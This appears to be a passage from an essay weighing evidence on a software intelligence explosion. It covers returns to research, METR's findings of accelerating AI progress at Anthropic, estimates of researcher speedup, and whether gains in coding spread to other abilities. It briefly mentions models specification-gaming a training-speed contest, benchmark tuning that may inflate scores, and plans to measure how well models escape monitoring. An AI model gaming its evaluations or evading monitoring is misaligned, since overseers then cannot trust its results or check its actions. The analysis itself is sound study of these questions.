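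| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 9,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.3 years |

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting value of r, with 1.2 near the middle. The range leans towards acceleration but includes values at which progress would almost stop. The paper also assumes that efficiency has an upper limit and that r falls as software approaches it, so even a high starting value doesn't produce unlimited growth.

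Research effort and computing power both have ratio scales, so r stays the same whichever scale is chosen for intelligence. This is an advantage over the proportionality thesis. But measuring efficiency means comparing methods that perform equally well, which requires choosing a test of performance, and the result can depend on the test and on the size of the models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same is true of large models, an AI that is very good at inventing algorithms would speed up only the smaller part of this progress, unless it was also good at finding or writing training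 data.

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Crediting researchers with the whole fourfold gain would be a mistake if much of it appeared only because developers bought more chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips stays fixed, so such gains would run out. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

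The argument also assumes that effective compute turns into ability. A doubling of effective compute can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, but nobody knows how much better a researcher it could train instead. If every doubling adds about the same amount of ability, ability accelerates along with efficiency. If each doubling adds less than the one before, ability could level off even while efficiency grows faster and faster, and we could not tell from r which case holds.

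### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He cites figures from medicine and farming as well as semiconductors. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, the US regulator approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

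Thorstad considers whether research would still get harder if AI systems did it. Research gets harder partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines may cope with that much better than people do. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so changing who does the research won't remove it.

The usual reply is that the calculation already includes falling productivity. Even when r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but growth is still exponential because the workforce doubles too. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an explosion, including an earlier one by Davidson, include this decline. Falling productivity prevents acceleration only if it falls faster than the workforce grows.

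His semiconductor example doesn't clearly meet that condition. The eighteenfold fall in productivity means that keeping up the old rate of progress took about eighteen times the effort, or just over four doublings. Over the same period, from 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of around 5. If transistors had been able to do the research, and twice as many had meant twice the research, the workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty. But they couldn't, and the industry needed engineers, factories and a great deal of money. Drug research looks much less promising, since productivity fell at least fortyfold without a matching increase in new drugs. The evidence from other fields therefore doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

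### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

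*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Without the company's recent unreleased models, the estimate was about 1.7. METR's broader judgement was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

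METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence for this, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's contribution. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR also warned that tuning to benchmarks might have inflated the scores, and that they might not reflect progress on less clearly defined work.

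METR measured index points per year, which have no natural unit, so "twice as fast" again assumes that the points are equal steps. This assumption matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

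### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Progress depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If methods provided half of the earlier progress and the growth of training compute stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provided two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She allows a range of 2 to 3.
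2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the increase has to be the square of the speedup, so between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The last figure means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is a much stronger claim than saying each has ten assistants. The figure has a natural unit, time, but Cotra infers it from index points and an assumed formula, and she calls it very uncertain.

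Informal polls at Anthropic produced answers as high as 12 times, but METR gave them little weight because staff had not thought about their answers for long. People are also poor judges of this. METR (2026) cites its own study from early 2025, in which participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points. When Anthropic suggested earlier that Mythos Preview had made its employees four times as productive, Redwood Research replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this was very unlikely if it meant getting four hours' work out of every hour in all their activities.

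Counting code avoids relying on opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Lines of code have a true zero, but they measure how much people write, not how much they discover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates from it that researchers are still more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but not all of his colleagues at METR agree.

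A randomised experiment would be better than any of these, but such experiments are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) found that developers left certain tasks out of a study because they were unwilling to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the study will underestimate AI's effect.

The second step of Cotra's estimate assumes that computing power for experiments did not speed up the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it did. He uses a model in which

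rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With experiment compute held fixed, doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If experiment compute doubles too, it takes only twice as much. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have sped up has good reason to give them more computing power, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Anthropic has more computing power to give. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because a company can spend more on experiments without making its main training runs grow faster.

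Which of them is right matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. AI can supply more labour as it improves, but chips still have to come from factories and money still has to come from investors or customers. The part of the acceleration that came from buying chips is therefore not self-amplifying, at least until AI also speeds up chip production.

The formula is also open to question. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster but the last tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. A model like Cotra's, where the speedup is the square root of the increase in labour, has no such cap. A hundredfold increase in labour speeds research up tenfold in Cotra's kind of model and about ninefold in Thorstad's, so the two would be hard to tell apart from observations up to that point. With ten thousand times the labour, the speedup is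 a hundredfold in Cotra's kind of model but still only about tenfold in Thorstad's. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

### AI systems working as researchers

In other studies, researchers give an AI system a research task and assess the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Running time has a natural unit, so both figures are meaningful ratios. But they cover only one kind of task, with an obvious target, and AI research as a whole does not speed up by the same factor as the program.

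How a model achieves such a gain may be more informative than the size of the gain. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Fable added new ideas to a strong existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, such as by going through the training images between 9 and 9.75 times instead of 10.5. Both approaches count as improvements if only training time is measured, but adjusting settings stops helping once they are right.

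Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on questions with no score to maximise. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' original authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. These verdicts have no units, and two papers give little evidence of how often agents would fail.

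Even so, the study suggests that AI agents are much better at the engineering in AI research than at the rest of it. METR noticed something similar at Anthropic, where AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently. AI could still speed up research a lot, because people can supply the judgement while machines do the other work. But then G, the ability that has to amplify itself, is the combined ability of people and machines, and the human part does not double every few months. The difference between agents' engineering and their other research skills may already be smaller, as developers have released stronger models since July.

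### Whether gains in coding and mathematics spread

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently published pretraining loss, a measure that one might expect to capture general improvement. It describes how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. It has a natural unit, the number of bits needed to encode the text, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool. However, each company measures loss on its own text, so people can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

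Measured ability can also rise without a matching fall in loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The differences come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the ones it gets right. Conversely, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, without an equal acceleration in capability, and researchers disagree about why.

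These examples matter for the Forethought models, which depend on effective compute turning into ability, and for whether gains in one ability transfer to others. Better prediction of text might be expected to help with almost anything, whereas reinforcement learning works most easily on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code. An index made largely of such problems will rise when developers train on them, even if nothing else improves. Kaplan does not propose replacing loss with the index alone. Anthropic wants to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well models can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

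AI agents also seem to be getting better at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on projects that a professional has already completed for pay, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good. When the test appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reports 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. This measure is easy to interpret, and it rose along with coding scores. However, the newer models also had better supporting software, so the gain is not due to the models alone.

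The same result shows that the spread is uneven. Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six, while models of its generation were completing software tasks that take a person many hours. Earlier evidence fits this pattern. Models had much shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight, their progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and models that could finish long programming projects designed no useful tests of AI. The correlations between benchmarks in different fields don't settle whether one ability brings others with it, because developers may be working on every field at once.

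To find out whether progress in one field brings progress in another, researchers would have to give a model extra training in only coding and mathematics, then test it on unrelated work. Without such an experiment, they can't tell whether an improvement in legal advice, for example, comes from better reasoning learned on mathematics or from legal examples in the training data.

Chalmers noted that it is enough for his argument if skilled AI researchers can build systems that have the abilities people care about, even if abilities don't spread by themselves. A machine that is excellent at AI research could train one model to negotiate and another to diagnose diseases, even if it was bad at both. But training a model usually takes many examples or many scored attempts. A computer can check a million proofs overnight, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and historians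 still disagree about whether some peace treaties were good. AI research ability seems most likely to bring other abilities with it where results are quick and easy to judge, and least likely in fields like diplomacy, where there are few examples and each takes years.
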